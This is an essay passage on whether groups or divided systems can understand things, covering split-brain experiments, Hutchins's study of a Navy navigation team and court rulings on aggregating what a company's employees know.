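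Defenders of a wholly modular mind mostly reply by loosening the definition of a module. Peter Carruthers allows a module to use some, but not all, outside information. Barrett and Kurzban (2006) count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. Their paper, *Modularity in cognition*, also describes how evolutionary psychologists extended the idea of modularity to reasoning, judgement and decision making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor's argument still holds for modules in his sense, so part of the disagreement is about what "module" means.

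Fodor objected that a mind can't be made only of specialised parts, because something has to send each result from perception to the right specialist, and whatever does the sending can't itself be a specialist. Clark Barrett answered that the perceptual systems put their results into a common pool, and each specialist takes up whatever fits it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape, so nothing has to do the sending. Carruthers suggested that language combines thoughts about different subjects. A sentence such as "the toy is to the left of the blue wall" puts a direction and a colour together, whichever systems worked them out.

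Both replies give the modules something to share, either a pool or a language. Fodor's opponents therefore seem to agree with him that modules cut off from one another's results would not be enough. Barrett's pool may not be enough either, because some facts become apparent only when several results are considered together. A module that recognises lights and one that recognises travel plans can each take what fits it from the pool without anything detecting that the two results conflict. Another module could check that pair, but a mind with 100 kinds of result would have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to check.

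### Showing a different picture to each half

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons have cut it in people with severe epilepsy when nothing else helped. The patients seemed remarkably normal afterwards. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this made Roger Sperry wonder what the bundle was for. He began with cats and monkeys, cutting both the bundle and the crossing of their optic nerves so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He trained the animals with one eye covered, then covered the other eye instead to test what the untrained hemisphere could do.

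In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients. The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at, and it controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives what she sees to the right, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. They could therefore show a word or picture to one hemisphere and ask for a response that the other controls. Researchers often say that a hemisphere "saw" or "knew" something. Bennett and Hacker would reject this wording, but the results don't depend on it.

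The early patients could name pictures shown on the right and objects in their right hand. When a picture was shown on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. Michael Miller, a former student of Gazzaniga's, gives a similar example in Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025). A blindfolded patient can't say that she has a comb in her left hand, but if someone tells her to use it, she runs it through her hair.

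*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments with a patient called Joe. In one, the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but had no idea why. In the other, he guessed aloud at a digit shown on the left, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. This looks like one person helping another, but de Haan and colleagues note that Joe may have known the answer all along and had trouble saying it.

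Two other experiments show how the cut affects thinking. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a test in which a patient's left hemisphere was shown a picture of a saucepan and then one of water, and the patient could infer boiling water. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the word "hot" was shown to one hemisphere of a patient called JW and "dog" to the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Both words had influenced the drawing, but he hadn't combined their meanings.

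### The shovel and the chicken

In Gazzaniga's best-known experiment, a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. He then chose matching pictures from a set of cards. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, both sensible choices. When the experimenter asked why he had chosen them, he explained both, though we might have expected him to admit that he couldn't explain the shovel. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he began, "Oh, that's simple," and said that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

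Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of whatever information it has. *Creative brains* describes it as unable to tolerate uncertainty. One patient's answer wouldn't establish that, but newer patients have given similar explanations. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked a woman they call TJ to copy patterns with coloured cubes. With her right hand she couldn't even arrange four cubes in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand and made the other as a mirror image.

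The patient with the shovel gave a good explanation by most ordinary standards. It was relevant and coherent, and it agreed with everything he could see. But the snow scene had caused his choice and played no part in his explanation. If the right hemisphere had received a picture of a garden bed and the left hand had still chosen the shovel, he would presumably have said the same thing about the chicken coop. An explanation is evidence of understanding only if it would have been different had the facts been different. (A language model can likewise give a mistaken account of how it did a sum.)

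We also learn little from the patient's answer about what the rest of his brain had worked out. Searle's man, asked in English, couldn't report on the Chinese conversation because nothing connected it to his English. The patient could talk about the chicken but not the snow for much the same reason, and in his case the choice of the shovel is independent evidence that the snow scene had affected him.

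### Divided perception, undivided response

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers. This challenged the view, held in textbooks for decades, that a split brain contains two conscious agents, only one of which can talk. Extensive tests on two patients with a completely cut corpus callosum confirmed that they couldn't compare things on the left with things on the right. But they could report whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, including when they were confident of their answers. Pinto and colleagues took this confidence as a sign of conscious perception.

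Volz, Gazzaniga and their colleagues thought that other explanations were at least as good. Some nerve pathways below the cortex survive the operation and may carry rough information about where things are. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, so the hemisphere that received the picture might have guided either hand. The hemispheres may also cue each other through tiny eye or face movements that an observer might not notice.

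One of Gazzaniga's earlier patients, LB, provides good evidence for cues. When a number from 2 to 9 appeared on his left, he could name it, but the time he took increased linearly with the number. LB explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Picking one of eight numbers takes only three bits of information ($\log_2 8 = 3$). This method can work when the experimenter offers a short list of possible answers, but it would hardly convey a snow scene.

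Pinto and his colleagues replied that their patients reacted about as fast when the other hemisphere had to respond, which seems to rule out their using cues. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had been practising for many years, and that Pinto's group gave no reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers. The two groups also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that a patient could report the location but not the identity of something on the wrong side, whereas Pinto's group reports that patients recognised both.

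Volz and colleagues also cite evidence that the hemispheres can work separately. In one experiment, patients remembered two different sequences of patterns, one on each side, which people with intact brains couldn't do. In another, spreading a display over both sides let patients find a target about twice as fast, but didn't help people with intact brains. Cutting the connection can evidently improve performance when the two halves have unrelated tasks. This doesn't show that there are two conscious beings, since many unconscious processes run in parallel in a healthy brain.

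In a 2020 review, de Haan and colleagues, who came from both sides of the dispute, agreed that the evidence couldn't settle how many conscious agents there are in a split brain. They suggested asking a patient to choose one of four options by imagining something, and using brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices regularly differed, it would be hard to maintain that one agent was making both. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues again concluded that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

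### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four new patients in Germany. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon stopped when an artery started to become congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in a part called the splenium. Anatomists associate the splenium with vision, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands.

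Researchers compared tasks that one hemisphere could do alone with tasks that needed both. In one test, an experimenter touched a patient's finger, and the patient showed the place on the same hand or the corresponding place on the other. The table gives the number of correct answers out of total attempts.

| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (fully cut) | TJ (fully cut) | LJ (fully cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
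| Show the place on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show the place on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Count fingers seen on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | no result |
| Count fingers seen on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | no result |

BT did as well on the tasks that needed both hemispheres, including those involving touch, as on the others. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports the same contrast in brain scans. Activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated in patients who had kept some fibres, even when only a centimetre was left, but this coordination broke down widely in those who had kept none. Miller thinks that BT's brain rerouted signals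 through the remaining fibres.

Some of these numbers are very small. BT passed the naming test for the left hand with four objects out of five, while NR failed it with three. The results for touch are more convincing, especially TJ's 4 out of 30. BT had also had much longer to recover. The researchers first tested him 70 months after his operation, compared with 6 months for NR, 26 for LJ and 34 for TJ. Another patient with only the splenium left did show some disconnection when tested within half a year of surgery, so the fibres may have needed time to take on new functions.

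The time since surgery also matters for the dispute with Pinto. Bekir and colleagues say that their fully cut patients showed no sign of responding in a unified way, and suggest that cues explain his results. But Discover magazine reported that Pinto's patients had their operations decades earlier, and that his team had itself suggested that patients might develop ways to reconnect information over the years. Both sets of results could be right if a fully divided brain slowly develops other routes between its halves. Those routes are probably limited. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) conference abstract describes simulations in which connections below the cortex were not enough to keep activity coordinated across the whole brain.

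### How much connection does one understander need?

BT's case suggests that the number of remaining fibres is a poor guide to disconnection. Most of his corpus callosum is gone, but he performs on these tests like someone with an intact one. There may be a threshold, since another patient, JKN, who may have kept a smaller piece of the splenium, did show some disconnection. One or two patients are too few to locate any threshold, and Miller lists this among the questions his team still wants to answer.

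What the connection carries seems to matter more. De Haan and colleagues report that patients with a full cut can usually tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, and can see movement from a dot on one side to a dot on the other. Most can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same. In one experiment, patients could identify a letter on either side and respond with either hand, but they mostly couldn't compare a letter on the left with one on the right. So a system can use each piece of information in some response and still be unable to use two of the pieces together. Being able to report each fact separately is therefore not enough for understanding, which requires the facts to be available together.

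On this evidence, a patient may count as a single understander of some things but not of others. He can follow a conversation, run a household and explain why people tip waiters. But on that occasion nothing in him understood how "hot" and "dog" belonged together, although either hemisphere might have understood it if given both words. There may then be no definite number of understanders in him. De Haan and colleagues mention philosophers with a similar view of consciousness, who think two agents in one head could share some experiences and not others.

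Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two. Tononi's theory implies that it contains two, because each hemisphere integrates far more information within itself than the two exchange. Recurrent processing theory allows a single mind to have experiences that it can't bring together or report. On that view, the patient might see both the claw and the snow but be unable to connect them. He still wouldn't understand how they were related, so a system could need more internal connection to be one understander than to be one conscious subject.

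The connection between the halves may not have to run through the corpus callosum, or even stay inside the skull. If LB's cues were muscle movements, one half of his brain was sending information to the other through his body. The cues were slow and carried only enough information to identify a digit. But a faster and richer exchange by the same route would be hard to dismiss just because part of it lay outside his brain.

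## A ship's navigation team

LB's cues were hard to observe, but people on the bridge of a ship pass results to one another by speaking, writing and drawing, so an observer with a tape recorder can follow nearly every step. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins made such recordings on US Navy ships in the 1980s. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats a ship's navigation team as a single cognitive system of people, charts and instruments. He calls thinking by such a system distributed cognition, and argues that a group can have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from its members' properties.

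### One position fix

Hutchins's main example is a helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. In *Review Symposium*, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe a team of up to ten people fixing the ship's position about every three minutes as it passes through San Diego harbour.

When someone gives the signal over the intercom, two sailors called pelorus operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. Each operator looks through an alidade, which lines up the landmark with a scale of degrees from the gyrocompass. The gyrocompass points to true north, so the operator can read off the landmark's true bearing, its direction measured clockwise from north. The plotter sets this angle on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws a line through the landmark on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on that line.

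| Who | What reaches them | What they do | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelorus operators | The names of landmarks and a signal | Sight a landmark and read the scale | A number, spoken over the intercom |
| Recorder | That number | Write it in the log | The same number, repeated aloud |
| Plotter | That number | Set the hoey and draw | A line on the chart |
| Fathometer operator | A reading from the depth sounder | Write down the depth | A figure in a record |
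| Navigator and assistant | The chart and the log | Check and interpret them | Orders to the helmsman |

A pelorus operator needs to recognise the right tower and read a scale, but he doesn't need to know where the ship is. The navigator knows how the whole process works, though even he relies mostly on the chart and the log. Nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

Two lines on a chart will usually cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong, so the team uses a third as a check. The bearings agree if the three lines nearly meet at a point, but if the lines enclose a large triangle, something has gone wrong. If a pelorus operator misreads 116° as 126°, the number he reports looks ordinary by itself. The size of the triangle depends on all three bearings, so it shows only when somebody puts them together.

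### Drawing instead of algebra

The plotter's lines solve a problem that would otherwise take some mathematics. Let $x$ and $y$ be the ship's distances east and north of some fixed point. If a landmark at $(x_i, y_i)$ has the true bearing $\theta_i$, then

$$x\cos\theta_i - y\sin\theta_i = x_i\cos\theta_i - y_i\sin\theta_i.$$

Two landmarks give two equations, which someone could solve for $x$ and $y$. The plotter draws two lines instead and looks at where they cross. A contributor to the mariners' online discussion *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees* quotes Hutchins as calling the chart an analog computer, because navigators could also write every problem they solve on it as equations.

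Navigators have a similar shortcut for speed. They measure the distance in yards between two fixes three minutes apart and drop the last two digits, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards.

Hutchins argues that such tools change the problem people have to solve and don't amplify anyone's abilities. The chart lets the plotter work by handling objects and recognising patterns, which people are good at, but it doesn't make him any better at algebra. Other people also did much of the work before the ship sailed. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, points out that engineers placed some of the landmarks to match the map.

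### When the gyrocompass failed

The ship once lost steam while entering harbour, which disabled the gyrocompass. The pelorus operators could then measure a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow. To convert this into a true bearing, the team had to know which way the bow was pointing, and it had only a magnetic compass for that.

A magnetic compass needs two corrections. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Appendix D* defines deviation as the error that nearby iron causes. It depends on the ship's heading, so sailors look it up on a card. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north. *Compasses*, a chapter in a navigation manual, explains that it differs from place to place and that charts give its value. The calculation is then

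$$\text{true bearing} = \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation} + \text{relative bearing}.$$

Easterly corrections count as positive and westerly ones as negative, and if the total reaches 360° the navigator subtracts 360°.

Suppose the compass reads 40°, the deviation is 2° east and the variation is 14° east. The ship's true heading is 40 + 2 + 14 = 56°. A lighthouse 60° clockwise from the bow therefore has a true bearing of 116°. Two towers at relative bearings of 130° and 325° have true bearings of 186° and 21° (381 − 360).

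If the team works out each bearing from scratch, it needs three additions for every landmark, or nine in all. If somebody first works out the ship's true heading and the others reuse it, the team needs only five additions, two for the heading and one for each landmark. The two corrections add up to 16°, which stays the same until the ship turns, so someone who remembers that sum can save another addition.

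*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the team searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the calculation and sharing it out before settling into a stable arrangement. Hutchins thinks that, in retrospect, this was the kind of solution we would hope a designer could produce, but nobody had designed it. The members had thought consciously about some aspects of their response, but the division of the mental work came from each member adapting to what he saw as the demands of his own task. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did, though they may have learned it afterwards.

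Such adjustments could add up. A busy plotter might start asking for numbers with the correction already included, and the recorder might find it quicker to note the true heading than to work it out again each time. Each would have solved his own small problem, and together they would have reduced nine additions to five. The same process could also have left the team with a poor arrangement if every improvement for the team had first made someone's own job harder.

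Whether the team "discovered" the solution depends on what discovery means. Hutchins's evidence supports the claim that the team became competent at the new task in a way nobody had planned, but understanding the solution would take more. If the ship had been turning during the sightings, the three relative bearings would have belonged to three different headings, and using one heading for all of them would have given a bad fix. Someone who understood the arrangement could have predicted this, while people who only adjust to their own tasks would have had to see the bad fixes before adjusting again.

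### What Hutchins says about Searle's room

Near the end of his book, Hutchins treats the Chinese room as a small sociocultural system. He thinks it clearly shows that the person in the room has different cognitive properties from the room as a whole. In his guide to the chapter, UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, he accuses mainstream cognitive scientists of assuming that a sociocultural system and the people in it have the same cognitive properties. He believes this mistake led researchers to locate symbols inside people's heads. According to Latour, Hutchins thinks a computer may describe a sociocultural system well, but not a human mind.

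Hutchins's claim about the room is correct as far as it goes, but he uses "cognition" broadly to mean computation, in which representations pass from one medium to another, as a bearing passes from the alidade to the log and then to the chart. Searle would agree that the room computes in this sense but deny that it understands. So Hutchins's claim supports Copeland's objection but doesn't show that the room understands anything.

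The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) criticises Searle for reducing the man in the room to an automaton and then equating this automaton with a computer. Nothing in the room extends the man's own abilities, whereas the plotter's tools let the plotter use abilities he already has. This helps to explain why the man in the room seems so helpless, but Searle isolated him on purpose, to find out what a program could provide by itself.

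For the same reason, the ship is a poor test of Searle's argument. The sailors know what a lighthouse is and why the ship must avoid the rocks beneath it. Even if the team as a whole understands where the ship is going, that may be only because its members already understand what their numbers stand for.

### Who knows where the ship is?

A single person can also do the team's job. Micronesian navigators sail between islands without charts, by watching the islands beside their route against the movement of the sun and stars. When no island is in sight, they use an imagined one beyond the horizon. Hutchins argues that they and Western navigators solve the same computational problem with different representations. We would all say a Micronesian navigator knows where his canoe is. If the Navy team does the same computation, perhaps we should say the team knows where the ship is.

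The philosopher of science Ronald Giere disagreed. He accepted that people and instruments can form a cognitive system, and he described the Hubble Space Telescope as part of one. But he thought that only the people in such a system have knowledge, consciousness and responsibility. On his view, the team produces the ship's position and the navigator knows it. Shalizi makes a similar distinction in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a review of Hutchins's book, where he says that thinking can be a collective activity, "which is not to say that societies have thoughts".

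Hutchins replies, in a chapter on learning to navigate, that his time on ships convinced him that some cognitive accomplishments are joint and belong to no individual. Hutchins (2008) adds that we often understand inferences, decisions and judgements better as properties of the distributed system. This is good advice for explaining a position fix, because an investigator who wants to find out why one went wrong has to follow the numbers across the bridge, not just examine one sailor's mind. But a good explanation of how the navigator came to know the position can include many things that don't know it, such as the alidade.

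Giere's view works well for the ordinary fix. The plotter can know the position as soon as the lines cross, and before that there is no fix for anyone to know. The Micronesian navigator can say where the ship would be had the current been stronger. Someone in the Navy team who reads the chart can say so too, and crediting that person with the knowledge leaves nothing out. Giere can also say that nobody knew how the new division of the arithmetic worked until somebody noticed it. A harder case for him is an organisation such as a bank, in which each employee knows one fact and nobody knows them all.

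### Is the chart part of the thinking?

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two philosophers, object to calling the whole arrangement a cognitive system. They argue that being coupled to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. In their joke, the pencil thought that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also hold that thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention, whereas a line on a chart has meaning only because navigators have agreed on it.

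Their warning about coupling is sound. The magnetic compass depends on the field produced by the earth's core, but nobody would include the core in the navigation team. Hutchins therefore needs a better reason than coupling to include the chart. He can point out that the chart stores earlier results, the plotter adds to them, and the next step depends on what he has added, whereas the earth's core only supplies an input.

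Andy Clark answered the joke by pointing out that a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, but is still part of what the monkey thinks with. This is a good answer, but it shows only that the chart *could* be part of a thinking system.

The objection about meaning is harder to answer, because the lines on the chart do depend on convention. A defender of distributed cognition can say that a system may use conventional signs if some of its parts have thoughts of their own, as the sailors do. Adams and Aizawa can reply that the sailors do the thinking and the chart is a tool. This dispute matters little to the question of understanding. Even if the chart is only a tool, the recorder and the plotter are still two thinkers whose work has to be combined, and it is still open whether they could jointly understand something that neither of them does.

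### How much the officer must grasp

The officer who oversees the plot checks it without repeating the sightings. According to Keller and Bazerman, experienced navigators develop a bodily sense of the ship's motion, and they can use it to notice that there is an error somewhere in the readings and calculations. But mostly the officer has to know how mistakes show up on the chart. If the last two fixes were 900 yards apart, the ship was making 9 knots. If the next fix is 2,400 yards further on, the ship would have had to make 24 knots, and he should ask whether the engines could have done that. He can also compare the depth on the chart at the plotted position with the depth the fathometer operator has recorded.

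Suppose after the gyrocompass fails, someone subtracts the variation of 14° instead of adding it. The true heading comes out as 28° instead of 56°, and all three bearings are 28° too small. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, so anyone who checked only the final addition for each landmark would find nothing wrong. On the chart, though, the three bearing lines will usually form a large triangle.

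This check can fail if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, because an equal error in every bearing then still produces three lines that meet at a point, but in the wrong place. An officer who has only learned that small triangles are good will be reassured, while one who understands the geometry will choose different landmarks or check the depth more carefully. The officer overseeing the plot doesn't need to be able to do everyone's job, but he does need to understand how their results depend on one another.

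Other members of the team catch mistakes too. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) found that navigation teams made surprisingly many errors. This wasn't apparent from the final positions, because the members detected and corrected virtually all of them. According to *The technology of team navigation*, AcaWiki's summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, sailors do several of the team's jobs over time, so they know one another's duties. They can also see one another's work and step in, and the actual division of labour looks very little like the official one. The members are therefore much less narrow than their official duties suggest, and the team's reliability depends on this.

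Hutchins simulated groups of neural networks that had to interpret a situation, and found that more communication was not always better. Networks that influenced one another strongly from the start tended to settle quickly on the same interpretation, even when it was wrong. A check is worth more if the person making it hasn't already adopted the answer. In another mariners' discussion, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, someone who watched Navy bridge teams at work between 1972 and 1987 recalls that a separate team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup.

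The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had no such comparison in June 1995, when the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was. More than 30 hours earlier, the cable to the antenna of its satellite receiver had come loose. The receiver went on showing positions, but it was now estimating them from the ship's speed and heading. The autopilot and the map on the radar screen used the same positions, so they agreed with the receiver. A separate radio receiver on board could have revealed the mistake, but the officers didn't regularly compare the two receivers. *On Your Watch* uses the accident to argue that automation not only replaces human work but also creates new ways for errors to arise and delays their discovery.

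## A bank whose employees each knew part of the facts

In Giere's view, the navigator knows where the ship is once the lines cross on the chart. In a large company, though, there may never be one person who has all the relevant facts. Courts sometimes have to decide whether the company itself knew them, because its guilt can depend on what it knew.

### Thirty-one withdrawals

In the 1980s, American banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a decision of the federal appeals court in Boston, describes how James McDonough, a regular customer, withdrew his money. He would ask for two to four blank cheques, make each payable to cash for between $5,000 and $9,000, and hand them all to one teller. The tellers entered each cheque separately on the bank's settlement sheets but gave him the cash in one lump sum, always more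 than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

Two $9,000 cheques required a report if he presented them together, although no single cheque did. Someone could therefore recognise the duty to report only by considering the cheques together.

Prosecutors charged the bank with 36 wilful failures to report between May 1983 and July 1984. The court dismissed five counts because McDonough had taken cashier's cheques on those occasions instead of cash, and the jury convicted the bank on the other 31. The bank was the only defendant found guilty. McDonough went free, as did two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, whom prosecutors had accused of helping.

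### The sum of what the employees knew

The trial judge told the jury that if any employee had learned at work that several cheques together required a report, the bank knew it too. She went further and said the bank's knowledge "is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three.

The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary". Large companies divide their operations into small components, and the court held that what a company knows about an operation is the sum of what is known in each component. A company should not be able to plead innocence by saying that no single employee had all the information and could have grasped its significance.

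The court had a point, because a company that could escape liability this way would have a reason to keep its employees ignorant. But if the jury believed the evidence, it didn't really need to combine what different employees knew, because at least one person knew all the relevant facts. Orlandella and Murphy knew both how McDonough withdrew his money and that the bank had to file reports. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy had told her McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and that Murphy once deliberately filed nothing because he was "a good customer". A May 1983 memo required head tellers to report transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed this duty with both Orlandella and Murphy.

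The judge didn't let the jury add up employees' intentions in the same way. To decide that the bank's failure to file was wilful, the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown what she called flagrant organisational indifference.

### Why other courts refused to add

The leading decision on the other side is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, SAIC, was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials, and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. It was also working for businesses involved in that kind of recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money. A jury found that SAIC had submitted 60 false claims and made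 17 false statements. The trial court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million, most of which came from tripling damages of nearly $2 million.

The trial judge had told the jury to treat the employees' knowledge as if it were "combined into one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The D.C. Circuit threw out the verdict on these claims and ordered a new trial. It said the instruction let a jury hold SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the government contract and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. It adopted another court's objection to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who might never have had contact with each other.

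The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The False Claims Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government can hold a company liable for arranging not to find out, without pooling its employees' knowledge. The D.C. Circuit also noted that proof of the bank's intent in the Boston case had depended on particular employees. It left open whether SAIC was liable, since some employees had apparently known about both the conflict rules and the other contracts, and a properly instructed jury could have relied on that.

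An English judge took a similar view in 2026. Johnson Matthey had sold a business in 2021, and the buyer claimed that the seller had lied in a warranty about key contracts. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Veranova Bidco v Johnson Matthey*, Mrs Justice Dias found that the seller had breached the warranty but dismissed the fraud claim. Mondaq's *Commercial Court decision confirms corporate dishonesty cannot be assembled* explains that the buyer couldn't prove fraud by combining what different executives knew. One identifiable person had to know the facts, see that they mattered to the warranty, and either know that the warranty was false or be reckless about whether it was. Simmons & Simmons' *Aggregated knowledge and fraud* reports that the buyer has permission to appeal.

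Refusing to add together what different employees know makes sense for lying. Suppose one executive knows that a company has lost its largest customer, while another signs a statement telling a buyer that it has lost none. Together they have the information needed to see that the statement is false, but neither has seen it. The company may owe the buyer money for the false statement, but nobody has lied, because a liar has to connect what she says with the fact that makes it false.

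### Knowledge in the way a company works

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant criticises the traditional English rule that a company's state of mind is that of its directors and a few other senior people. The rule works for a small firm whose owner decides everything, but it often fails for large companies, where knowledge is spread among many employees below board level or a computer handles the transactions. Bant proposes that courts look instead at the company's "systems of conduct, policies and practices". A company has no memory of its own, so it needs such systems to coordinate changing staff over many years. In her view, the systems a company adopts reveal and embody its intentions.

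Her standard illustration is a cook who follows a recipe. We can tell from the cook's actions that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs or a helper folds in the flour believing that this will ruin the cake. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and never changes the method, it becomes hard to believe that they were meant to be sponge cakes. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, adds that we may normally assume a company knows the critical features of its own systems, because otherwise they would work only by luck. She would therefore make the company prove that what happened was an accident or a mistake.

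Bant's approach fits McDonough's withdrawals well, though she doesn't discuss them in these terms. The tellers had to add up his cheques to give him the right amount, so the bank's way of serving him had to take account of the total. Its memo and branch manual contained the rule about combined amounts, and the bank served him in the same way on 31 occasions. A court could infer from this that the bank knew about the reportable withdrawals, without treating everything an employee knew as the bank's knowledge.

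Australia's highest court took up the idea in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered vocational courses that students could pay for with government loans. It removed enrolment safeguards that it knew reduced the risk of enrolling people who were unsuitable or didn't realise they had enrolled. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the college claimed and kept about $54 million in public money for such students. The court found that the college had acted unconscionably.

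Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman separately reached a similar position, but he described only systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon also included practices that develop without formal approval. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning. Bant calls the court's endorsement "necessarily partial", since the judges dealt only with the issues in that case.

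The approach has since spread to a different kind of claim. In April 2026, Justice Craig of the Supreme Court of Victoria approved it as a way to prove a public body's state of mind in a case about misuse of public office, according to *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), a repository entry by Bant's own university, the University of Western Australia. Cheong argues that English courts have begun to reason in a similar way when deciding whether a parent company owes a duty to people harmed by its subsidiaries, though the Veranova decision shows that they haven't done so for fraud.

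Bant explains better than the trial judge in Boston what makes separate facts the company's own, because she requires them to play a part in what the company does. But a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what would happen if the eggs were left out, and a company's systems may likewise show what it intends and which steps it takes without showing that it understands why they work. The college seems to have understood more than that, since it had evidently connected its safeguards with the enrolments they prevented. But its acting chief executive for part of the period, whom the courts also held liable, knew the essential facts himself, so the college isn't a clear example of understanding that no individual had.

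### From facts to connections

Logicians have an exact definition of what people could know if they pooled their information. Let $K_i$ be the set of facts that person $i$ knows, and let $\mathrm{Cn}(X)$ be everything that follows logically from a set of facts $X$. A group of $n$ people has *distributed knowledge* of a statement $p$ if

$$p \in \mathrm{Cn}(K_1 \cup K_2 \cup \dots \cup K_n).$$

Suppose employee A knows that the bank must report withdrawals of more than $10,000. B knows that cheques cashed together count as one withdrawal, and C knows that McDonough has just cashed two $9,000 cheques together. These facts together imply that the bank must file a report, but none of the employees knows enough to conclude this alone. The three therefore have distributed knowledge that a report is due, but nobody will file it if they never talk to one another.

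Under this definition, three mathematicians who each know one axiom have distributed knowledge of every theorem that follows from the three axioms, including theorems that nobody has proved. One mathematician who knows all three axioms would also count as knowing all those theorems. Facts can be pooled by definition, as the judge in Boston did, but someone has to work out a proof, and until then there is no grasp of how the theorem depends on the axioms. If understanding means grasping such dependence, adding up what people know can't produce it.

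No employee has to make the connection. A computer could add up each customer's withdrawals for the day and print a report whenever they passed $10,000, which would make the bank competent at reporting even if no employee had noticed anything. But the bank would still lack the suspicion, which some of McDonough's tellers had, that he was a bookmaker arranging his withdrawals to avoid reports. In an earlier case discussed by the First Circuit, a customer named Anzalone bought nine cheques on nine different days, each for less than $10,000 and together worth $75,000. A program that reset its totals every morning would miss this pattern, but a teller who understood why people split up their withdrawals might notice it.

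### When does a group understand something?

The simplest answer is that a group understands something when most or all of its members do. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd calls this a deflationary account, because it treats the group's understanding as nothing more than its members' understanding. The account works for a school class that understands fractions, but less well for a company whose employees all privately understand the reporting rule but have no procedure for applying it. The company would count as understanding the rule, even though it might not be able to answer a question about it or file a report.

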